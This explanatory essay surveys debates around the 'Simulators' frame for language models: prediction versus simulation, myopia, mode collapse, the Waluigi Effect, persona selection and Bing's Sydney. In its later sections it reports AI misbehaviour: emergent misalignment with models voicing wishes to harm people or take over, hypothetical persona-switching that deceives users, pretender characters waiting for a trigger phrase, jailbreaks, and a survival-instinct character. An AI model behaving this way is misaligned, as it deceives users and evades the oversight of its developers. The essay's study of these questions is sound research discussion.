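In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argued against the view that a model trained on human text could never exceed human ability. He gave the example of a list of large numbers, each followed by its two prime factors, which probably exists somewhere on the internet. Anyone can write such a list by multiplying primes, but a model has to factor each number to predict what comes next. Similarly, an actress who plays someone so well that she makes the same mistakes has to foresee those mistakes, and need not be prone to them herself. Yudkowsky concluded that GPT's training task is harder than being a human, that GPTs would therefore be unlikely to think as humans do, and that they are predictors, "not Imitators, nor Simulators".

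The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit objected that the comparison of difficulty makes little sense, because human brains also predict their inputs, and perfectly predicting the activity of a retina would be as hard as perfectly predicting the internet. In the discussion under *GPTs are Predictors not Imitators*, Yudkowsky explained that he was claiming only that the training task keeps rewarding ability after a model reaches the human level. janus had already made much the same point, writing that a system able to predict everything is more formidable than any of the people it predicts.

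A later reviewer of "Simulators" developed another of Yudkowsky's examples, a hash followed by the message it came from. A hash is a fingerprint of a message that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Whoever posted the pair had the message first, but the model receives the hash first, so replaying the writer's actions in order would not help it. The reviewer took this as evidence that GPT does not work internally by simulation.

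Defenders answered that "Simulators" makes almost no claim about the network's internals. The text evolves, each added token is one step of time, and the "physics" is whatever the network computes between steps. On that reading, the hash example does not refute the essay. Bereska and Gavves hold a stronger view, which they call the simulator hypothesis, that a model trained hard enough on text prediction will simulate the causal processes behind the text. Yudkowsky's argument is better than theirs, because a method for factoring a number need not resemble the multiplication that produced it. janus is partly to blame for the confusion, having written at length about models that learn the physics of their training data.

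### Good predictions and bad rollouts

In *Two problems with Simulators as a frame*, Ryan Greenblatt raises an objection that holds even if the essay concerns only text. janus had claimed that as a model gets better at prediction, its rollouts become harder to tell from real samples. Greenblatt agrees that this is true of a perfect predictor but shows that it can fail badly for a very good one.

A tiny increase in a model's prediction loss puts no limit on how strange its long rollouts can become. A contrived example proves this. If an existing model is altered to give a 1% probability at every position to a special marker that never occurs in the training text, its average loss rises by −log₂ 0.99, or less than 0.015 bits per token. In a rollout, however, the marker has a 1% chance of being drawn at each step, so the chance that it appears somewhere in 1,000 tokens is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99.996%.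 After that the model can do anything, because the training text has no examples of what follows the marker.

Something similar might happen without a marker if a model can recognise its own writing. Some users of base models report that larger ones often start to write as if they know a language model is producing the text. In the comments on *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, one reader was sceptical and asked for examples. Another had seen the same thing but was not allowed to share the outputs. The evidence was anecdotal, and a controlled test would need to select rollouts at random, since a curator can unintentionally pick the uncanny ones.

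Greenblatt also complains that "simulation" suggests one definite world, when the model is averaging over many. Greenblatt gave code-davinci-002 an opening about John McCain tending bar at a seedy nightclub and estimated from rough sampling that it assigned about a 90% probability to the text being from the satirical newspaper The Onion. The opening gave little indication of which writer or which year. A commenter had always taken "simulator" to mean a spread of possible worlds that narrows as the text goes on. Greenblatt accepted this as the right reading of janus but not as the ordinary meaning of the word.

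### Myopia and the closing loop

People often describe GPT as myopic, meaning that it deals only with the next token. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (2023) separates three meanings of the word. It was posted under janus's name, and GPT-4 wrote most of it, with a person choosing the branches in Loom.

GPT is not myopic if "myopic" means ignoring the future. To choose between "a" and "an", the model has to estimate which word will follow.

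GPT is also not myopic if the term means that all computation at a position serves only the next token. Later positions can look up results computed at earlier ones, and training adjusts the earlier computation to be useful later. For example, a model that reads "The Eiffel Tower" starts retrieving facts such as the tower's location before the text requires them. This is only suggestive, since those facts might also help a little with the next word. Researchers at Conjecture trained four ordinary models and four in which they blocked this adjustment, ranging from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Blocking it reduced performance only a little in the smallest model and more in larger ones, but they published no figures. Caspar Oesterheld added that a model gives up accuracy now for accuracy later only when its capacity is limited.

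The third meaning, consequence-blindness, is the one janus's safety argument depends on. Training never scores the model on the effects of its output, because the training text already exists. This is no longer strictly true when developers train new models on text that older models wrote.

Kulveit and Hadshar base their main objection on this exception in *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* (2023). Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which a brain reduces its prediction errors both by revising its model of the world and by acting to make the world fit the model. "Simulators" assumes that GPT only predicts. But suppose GPT finds a good way to explain a formula, and thousands of users learn it and repeat it in papers and blogs. The next model trains on those pages, which reinforces the same explanation. GPT has then made the world easier to predict, without needing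 a goal of doing so.

janus agreed with most of this in reply and accepted that only a predictor cut off from the effects of its output is blind to consequences. They were less sure what such a loop would aim at. An animal has built-in expectations, such as a normal body temperature, that act as goals. A model without them might simply push the world towards being predictable.

How much this matters depends on the speed of the loop. Within a single training run, the data are still fixed and the original argument holds. Across generations of models, the process works more like natural selection, favouring outputs that spread. In *Bridging Predictive Minds*, Kulveit found that language models at the time fitted the theory except that they lacked a tight loop between acting and perceiving the results. In the 2024 AXRP interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, he was still discussing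 what would follow if the loop closed.

### From a frame to a safety plan

"Simulators" is long and full of LessWrong jargon, and Scott Alexander's 2023 summary on Astral Codex Ten is a much easier introduction. Alexander reduced the categories to agent, genie and oracle, and described GPT as something that wears masks, such as Darth Vader or ChatGPT's helpful assistant. But a mask suggests a face behind it, which janus had chosen the word "simulator" to avoid. Alexander was also unsure whether the idea gave alignment researchers anything they could not get by thinking about agents directly.

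*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) proposes a practical use for the simulator argument. It treats a language model as a predictor of the world and suggests giving the model prompts whose most likely continuation is useful and safe, such as good alignment research by people. This would avoid having to solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it knows. The paper favors the term "predictor" over "simulator", for reasons close to Greenblatt's.

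Their main worry is that the model may predict the output of another AI. Suppose, again for illustration, that the model gives a 99% prior probability to a human author and 1% to a powerful AI. The prompt describes a research result so brilliant that a human would produce it with probability 0.001 and the AI with probability 0.5. Under the mixture formula, multiplying each prior by the matching probability gives 0.00099 for the human and 0.005 for the AI, so the AI is now about five times as likely to be the author. If that AI is malign, the model may accurately predict a malign document, and the reader may not notice.

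As *Conditioning Predictive Models* explains, a more ambitious request is therefore more likely to produce unsafe text, because it conditions the model on something less likely. The plan looks best while the model assigns a low probability to a malign superintelligence already existing. If that probability is well below 50%, conditioning on a good outcome can do much better than simply hoping for one. janus had raised a different problem with the crudest version of the plan, which is to ask for a solution to alignment written 2,000 years from now. A finite model might do badly at writing out the finished article in order, even if it could have reached the answer by simulating, step by step, the people who worked on the problem.

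## Chat assistants: mode collapse, Sydney, Claude and persona research

"Simulators" describes base models, but most people use chat assistants, which post-training has shaped into a single character. In November 2022, about two months after "Simulators", janus published *Mysteries of mode collapse*, their first long discussion of how post-training changes a model.

### "Are bugs real?"

The essay compares davinci, the original GPT-3 base model, with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. janus gave both models the question "Are bugs real?" and sampled several continuations from each. The base model's continuations varied widely, but text-davinci-002 kept replying that there was no one answer to the question, and many tokens in that reply had a probability above 99%. The tuned model produced almost the same paragraph for "Are AIs real?"

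Perhaps OpenAI's tuning data contained tactful replies to controversial questions, and the model overused them. The model's fiction was harder to explain that way. When janus tried to generate stories in the style of the forum 4chan about a lawyer working for Google's chatbot LaMDA, the narrator kept walking out just as the story was getting started.

janus got a cleaner comparison by asking the models for a random integer between 0 and 100. davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42. The tuned model, text-davinci-002, put about 10% to 70% on one number, depending on the prompt, and that number was usually 97, 33 or 42. People are also bad at making up random numbers, so janus tried prompts in which someone reports the roll of a fair die. The tuned model then gave the highest number the most probability. It came close to an even spread only when the prompt imitated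 a Python interpreter.

Raising the temperature did not bring the variety back. A temperature of T replaces each token's probability p with one proportional to p^(1/T). Raising T makes unlikely tokens more likely, including bad ones. Suppose one token has a probability of 99%, ten sensible alternatives share just under 1%, and 50,000 nonsensical tokens share 0.001%. At T = 1.4, the first token has about 93%. At T = 1.9, it has 60%, the sensible alternatives share 16%, and the nonsensical tokens share 24%. janus saw a similar pattern, with little change at 1.4 and incoherent text at 1.9.

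janus also edited the reply partway through and let the model continue. After they inserted a sentence about people who naively take shadows for substance, the reply still ended with exactly the same sentence as before. janus called such endings attractors and found none in the base model, even at low temperature. The repeated ending departs from the simulator picture, in which a changed sentence should lead to a different continuation.

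The essay's original title ended with "due to RLHF". Eleven days later, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* withdrew that explanation, because OpenAI had fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on highly rated samples rather than using RLHF. janus had discussed the supposed effects of RLHF with dozens of people over several months, and none of them had corrected the mistake. A follow-up in March 2023, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reported that the collapse was stronger in text-davinci-002 than in RLHF models, and that some RLHF models had more varied outputs than base models.

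Training on rewards can still have the same effect. Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, told janus about a model that researchers there had accidentally over-trained to write positive text. Whatever story it began with, it ended up describing a wedding party.

### How much variety is lost, and where

Some of the narrowing is deliberate. If a claim is 80% likely to be true, a user is better served by a model that always answers "probably" than by one that answers "yes" 80% of the time and "no" the rest. Post-training also reduces variety by removing wrong answers.

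Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced the loss of diversity through Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. They sampled 16 outputs for each prompt across 15 tasks and measured how much the outputs differed in meaning. The table gives the changes as percentages of the base model's diversity.

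| Version | Imitating example answers | Learning from preferred and rejected answers | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | only stage | 93% |

The Think version first trained on about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by only two other models, and lost most of its diversity at that stage. The Instruct version started from that narrowed model and regained some diversity by training on a wider range of sources. RL-Zero, trained with reinforcement learning alone, lost little. janus's correction therefore suggests more generally that imitating a narrow set of good answers can narrow a model more than reinforcement learning does. However, RL-Zero isn't an equivalent assistant. In creative writing it kept nearly all the base model's diversity but won only about half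 of its comparisons with the base model, while Think and Instruct won more than 97% of theirs.

Those better stories were more alike, even though their vocabulary was more varied. On tests with checkable answers, the harmful share of the lost diversity varied by task. Counting only correct answers, 83% of the drop in diversity remained on a test of following instructions, but only 38% remained on a set of short programming problems.

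Models from different companies also give similar responses. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They scored the similarity of each pair of responses, with a maximum of 1. A single model's responses had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases, and the averages between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. In their best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time, most responses compared time to a river and a smaller group to a weaver.

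In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the metaphor request with 15 newer models and found a river in 80.5% of the responses. But they doubted the broader measurement, because two responses that expressed different ideas still scored above 0.8 between 20% and 32% of the time, just from answering the same prompt. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored that high two to three times as often, so an effect remains. Neither group collected human answers for comparison, so we don't know whether people given the same request would use rivers less often.

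A good prompt may recover much of the missing variety. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes Verbalized Sampling, a 2025 technique in which a model is prompted for, say, five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, and one is then drawn according to those probabilities. The rationale is that human raters prefer familiar text, so training on their ratings makes a single answer typical, while a list leaves room for less typical ones. The probabilities may add little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the technique with a plain request for all the answers to simple questions. With up to 100 answers and the instructions in the user's prompt, GPT-4o covered 93% of the possible answers under the plain request and 87% under Verbalized Sampling. A small Llama model covered 92% and 94%.

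Schaeffer and colleagues also increased variety through prompting. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changing how a model is used cannot solve the problem alone, but they tested this by switching off the model's written reasoning, which is quite different from asking for variety. *PRISM* (October 2026) still treats mode collapse as an obstacle to further training, because reinforcement learning stalls when a model keeps producing versions of the same solution.

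### The Waluigi Effect

Mode collapse suggests that post-training fixes a model on one character. Nardo (2023), in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-Post)*, argued that post-training also makes that character's opposite easy to elicit. The effect is named after Waluigi, the villainous counterpart of Nintendo's Luigi. People often credit janus with the term and the essay, but *Janus* lists both as misattributions; janus commented on a draft of the essay.

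Nardo gives three versions of the explanation. Rules tend to appear in texts where someone breaks them, so a rule is evidence that a violation is coming. Describing a character's traits takes a lot of information, but once a model has the traits, reversing them takes very little. Stories also tend to pair a hero with an opposite. If a character in a dialogue insists under questioning that he hates croissants, a reader may well suspect he secretly loves them.

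The essay also conjectures that long conversations eventually end with the bad character, or waluigi, because a rude remark rules out a character who is always polite, whereas a rude character can make polite remarks while pretending. But polite remarks are still evidence against a pretender. Suppose a pretender slips with probability 0.05 on each turn and an honest character never does. The pretender gets through 50 turns without a slip with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If the two were equally likely at the start, 50 turns without a slip reduce the pretender's probability from 50% to about 7%. The chance of ever seeing a slip cannot exceed the pretender's initial 50%.

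Commenters on *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* made this objection with a similar example, and others replied that a language model can use only a limited stretch of text. If it can use only the last 50 turns, the pretender's probability never falls much below 7%. A slip then has about a 0.36% chance of appearing each turn, and would take roughly 280 more turns on average. With a 200-turn window, the chance falls to less than two in a million per turn. Nardo conceded that the change was not inevitable, since a model could also get stuck in some other behavior, such as repeating one word forever.

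Nardo also suggested that the remaining pretenders might never slip by accident and would wait for a particular phrase. Good conduct would then be no evidence against a pretender, and RLHF would not remove it, because it would earn the same ratings as an honest character. But a commenter pointed out that equal ratings are no reason to expect training to make the pretender *more* likely than the honest character. *thoughts on the waluigi effect* adds that when a good trait is simple and both it and its opposite are already in the training text, further training on the good trait should not make the opposite easier to produce. A proper test would compare how much prompting it takes to produce the opposite behaviour before and after such training. The successful jailbreaks Nardo cites show only how easy it is afterwards.

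### The assistant as a character

*Role Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023), published in Nature, treats a chatbot as playing a role. This lets people use ordinary words such as "belief" and "deceive" about the role without claiming that the network has human characteristics. The paper applies this idea to apparent deception and apparent self-awareness. When a chatbot states a falsehood, for instance, it may be playing a liar or an honest person with bad information. Imperial College London's *Large Language Models* explains that the model can also play many roles at once, which is close to janus's view of simulacra. As Glessmer (2025) notes, Shanahan and colleagues warn that a chatbot playing a character with a survival instinct could do as much harm as a person under serious threat.

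Anthropic's researchers later turned this approach into a more testable theory. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that training on text teaches a model to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. They argue that post-training then refines one of these, "the Assistant", whose traits largely explain how the product behaves. They say the idea is not original and cite "Simulators" among its sources. They add to janus's account the claim that each training example is evidence about what sort of character would give that answer.

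The best evidence for the persona model is emergent misalignment. Researchers trained models to write insecure code in reply to ordinary programming requests, and the models then expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. Someone who secretly sabotages code is more likely to be malicious in general, so the persona model predicts a broad change in behavior. In a stranger case, models trained to use archaic bird names said the United States had 38 states, as though the Assistant lived in the nineteenth century.

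The theory also explains a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt asks for insecure code. The training answers stay the same, but the model no longer becomes broadly misaligned. Suppose a malicious programmer is 50 times as likely as a helpful one to add a flaw that nobody requested. Each unrequested flaw then multiplies the odds of malice by 50. If the user asked for the flaw, both programmers would supply it, so the odds barely change. The difference would be hard to explain if models simply copied the answers they see. Marks and colleagues think it is too strong to claim that training always works exactly like this kind of updating.

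Emergent misalignment supports only part of Nardo's case for the Waluigi Effect. It suggests that bad traits occur together. But it resulted from training on bad behaviour, so it does not show that training on good behaviour makes the opposite behaviour easier to elicit.

Other evidence comes from inside the networks. In GPT-4o, researchers found a pattern of activity that was stronger in the misaligned versions and also appeared on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Strengthening or weakening this pattern changed the misaligned behaviour. Anthropic's *assistant axis* paper reports that the internal activity of many personas differed most along one axis, which tracked how much each persona resembled an assistant. The same axis exists in base models, before post-training has created an assistant. Marks and colleagues admit that such findings may be biased towards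 the theory if patterns from the original training are easier to interpret than new ones.

### Is there anything behind the character?

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant accounts for all of a chatbot's goal-directed behaviour. The "shoggoth", a popular image of an alien creature wearing a friendly mask, represents one extreme of the possibilities they describe, in which the network has goals of its own. At the other extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. This second view is close to janus's comparison of GPT to the laws of physics.

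In between, post-training might create a simple mechanism that switches between personas. For example, a model might be able to play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to play Bob whenever the subject comes up. Bob would be telling the truth and Alice would never answer the question, so checking each persona for honesty would not reveal that the system as a whole was deceiving the user.

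Experiments have not settled which view is right. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as part of a programming notebook, much as a base model might. That counts against a hidden agent with the same goals everywhere. But the Assistant's preferences can appear even where the Assistant isn't speaking. In one test, a user promises to flip a coin, where heads means the task is a harmless probability puzzle and tails means it is a program to poison a city's water. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the user's message, it gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. Across many versions of the test, its base model usually gave each outcome close to 50%.

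Pure prediction alone wouldn't explain why the model favours the puzzle. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network may have preferences, that it may predict stories in which the Assistant gets what it wants, or that the Assistant's traits may have leaked into other characters. All three fit the result, which makes the theory hard to refute at this point. Marks and colleagues also explain un-humanlike mistakes as failed attempts to simulate a character. That may be correct, but without a way to recognise a failed attempt in advance, the same explanation could be given for almost any mistake.

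Heavy reinforcement learning is a more serious challenge. Networks can learn superhuman chess from random starting weights, with no human games to imitate, so goal-directed behaviour does not require a persona. As developers increasingly train models by rewarding them for completing long tasks, the original characters may matter less. In the discussion of *the persona selection model*, one commenter argued that such training would gradually distort the Assistant until it was no longer distinct from the network. The reply compared this to the forelimbs of mammals, which have a common origin but are now very different. On that view, the final system could develop from a persona that is a poor guide to its behaviour.

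Marks and colleagues expect more post-training to allow more agency outside personas. Post-training grew considerably during 2025, and they had not found the theory less useful, but this was an impression not backed by measurements. The Olmo results do not refute the objection either, since a model can keep its variety of outputs while acquiring new goals.

### Sydney, Claude and the long conversation

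janus's own later work has concentrated on the personalities and welfare of chat models. An early subject was Sydney, the character that emerged from Microsoft's Bing chatbot in February 2023 and became hostile or emotional in some conversations. *Bing chat is the AI fire alarm* quotes janus's description of a high-strung character with "a sense of self, brimming with indignation and fear", and objects that it is too judgemental.

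Dan Sinker, whom Willison (2023) quotes, thought that people who talked to Bing for hours were mostly talking to themselves. The chatbot could use only a small window of text, so a testy user got testy replies. Microsoft also found that in long chats the model could confuse who had said what and continue the argument. This explains much of the escalation, but not why ChatGPT behaved so differently. Part of the reason is probably that Sydney was a version of GPT-4 without RLHF, which also weakens Nardo's suggestion that RLHF had made Bing worse.

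Nardo also argued that Bing turned from polite to rude but never back, as the Waluigi Effect would predict. But users were far more likely to publish a dramatic breakdown than a quiet recovery, and Microsoft soon limited conversations to between 10 and 15 messages, so the published transcripts could not show how often either change happened.

The same difficulty affects janus's writing on Anthropic's Claude models, which relies heavily on long conversations. A single genuine transcript can prove that a model is capable of something, and long acquaintance with a model can suggest questions that a standard test would never include. Mode collapse was a discovery of this kind. Like curated Loom stories, though, transcripts are much weaker evidence of what a model is usually like. The conversation may also change the behavior being studied. Marks and colleagues cite evidence that emotional conversations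 move a model's internal activity away from its usual assistant region. To separate the model's traits from the user's influence, researchers could have many people start conversations with fresh copies of the model using the same openings, and have judges rate the results without knowing who wrote the prompts.

Claims about experience are even harder to assess, because a fluent first-person report can be false. Claude has written of "our ancestors" when explaining why humans crave sugar, and it once told a customer that it was wearing a navy blazer. Marks and colleagues still recommend generally treating the Assistant as if it had moral status, whether or not it does, partly because a character that believes people have mistreated it might act resentfully.

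In August 2026 janus complained that personas are a poor main abstraction for understanding these models. The coin-flip experiment gives this some support, because the preference appeared in the user's words. Any replacement abstraction would also have to explain why training on the same insecure code makes a model broadly malicious when nobody asked for the code, but leaves its character largely intact when someone did.
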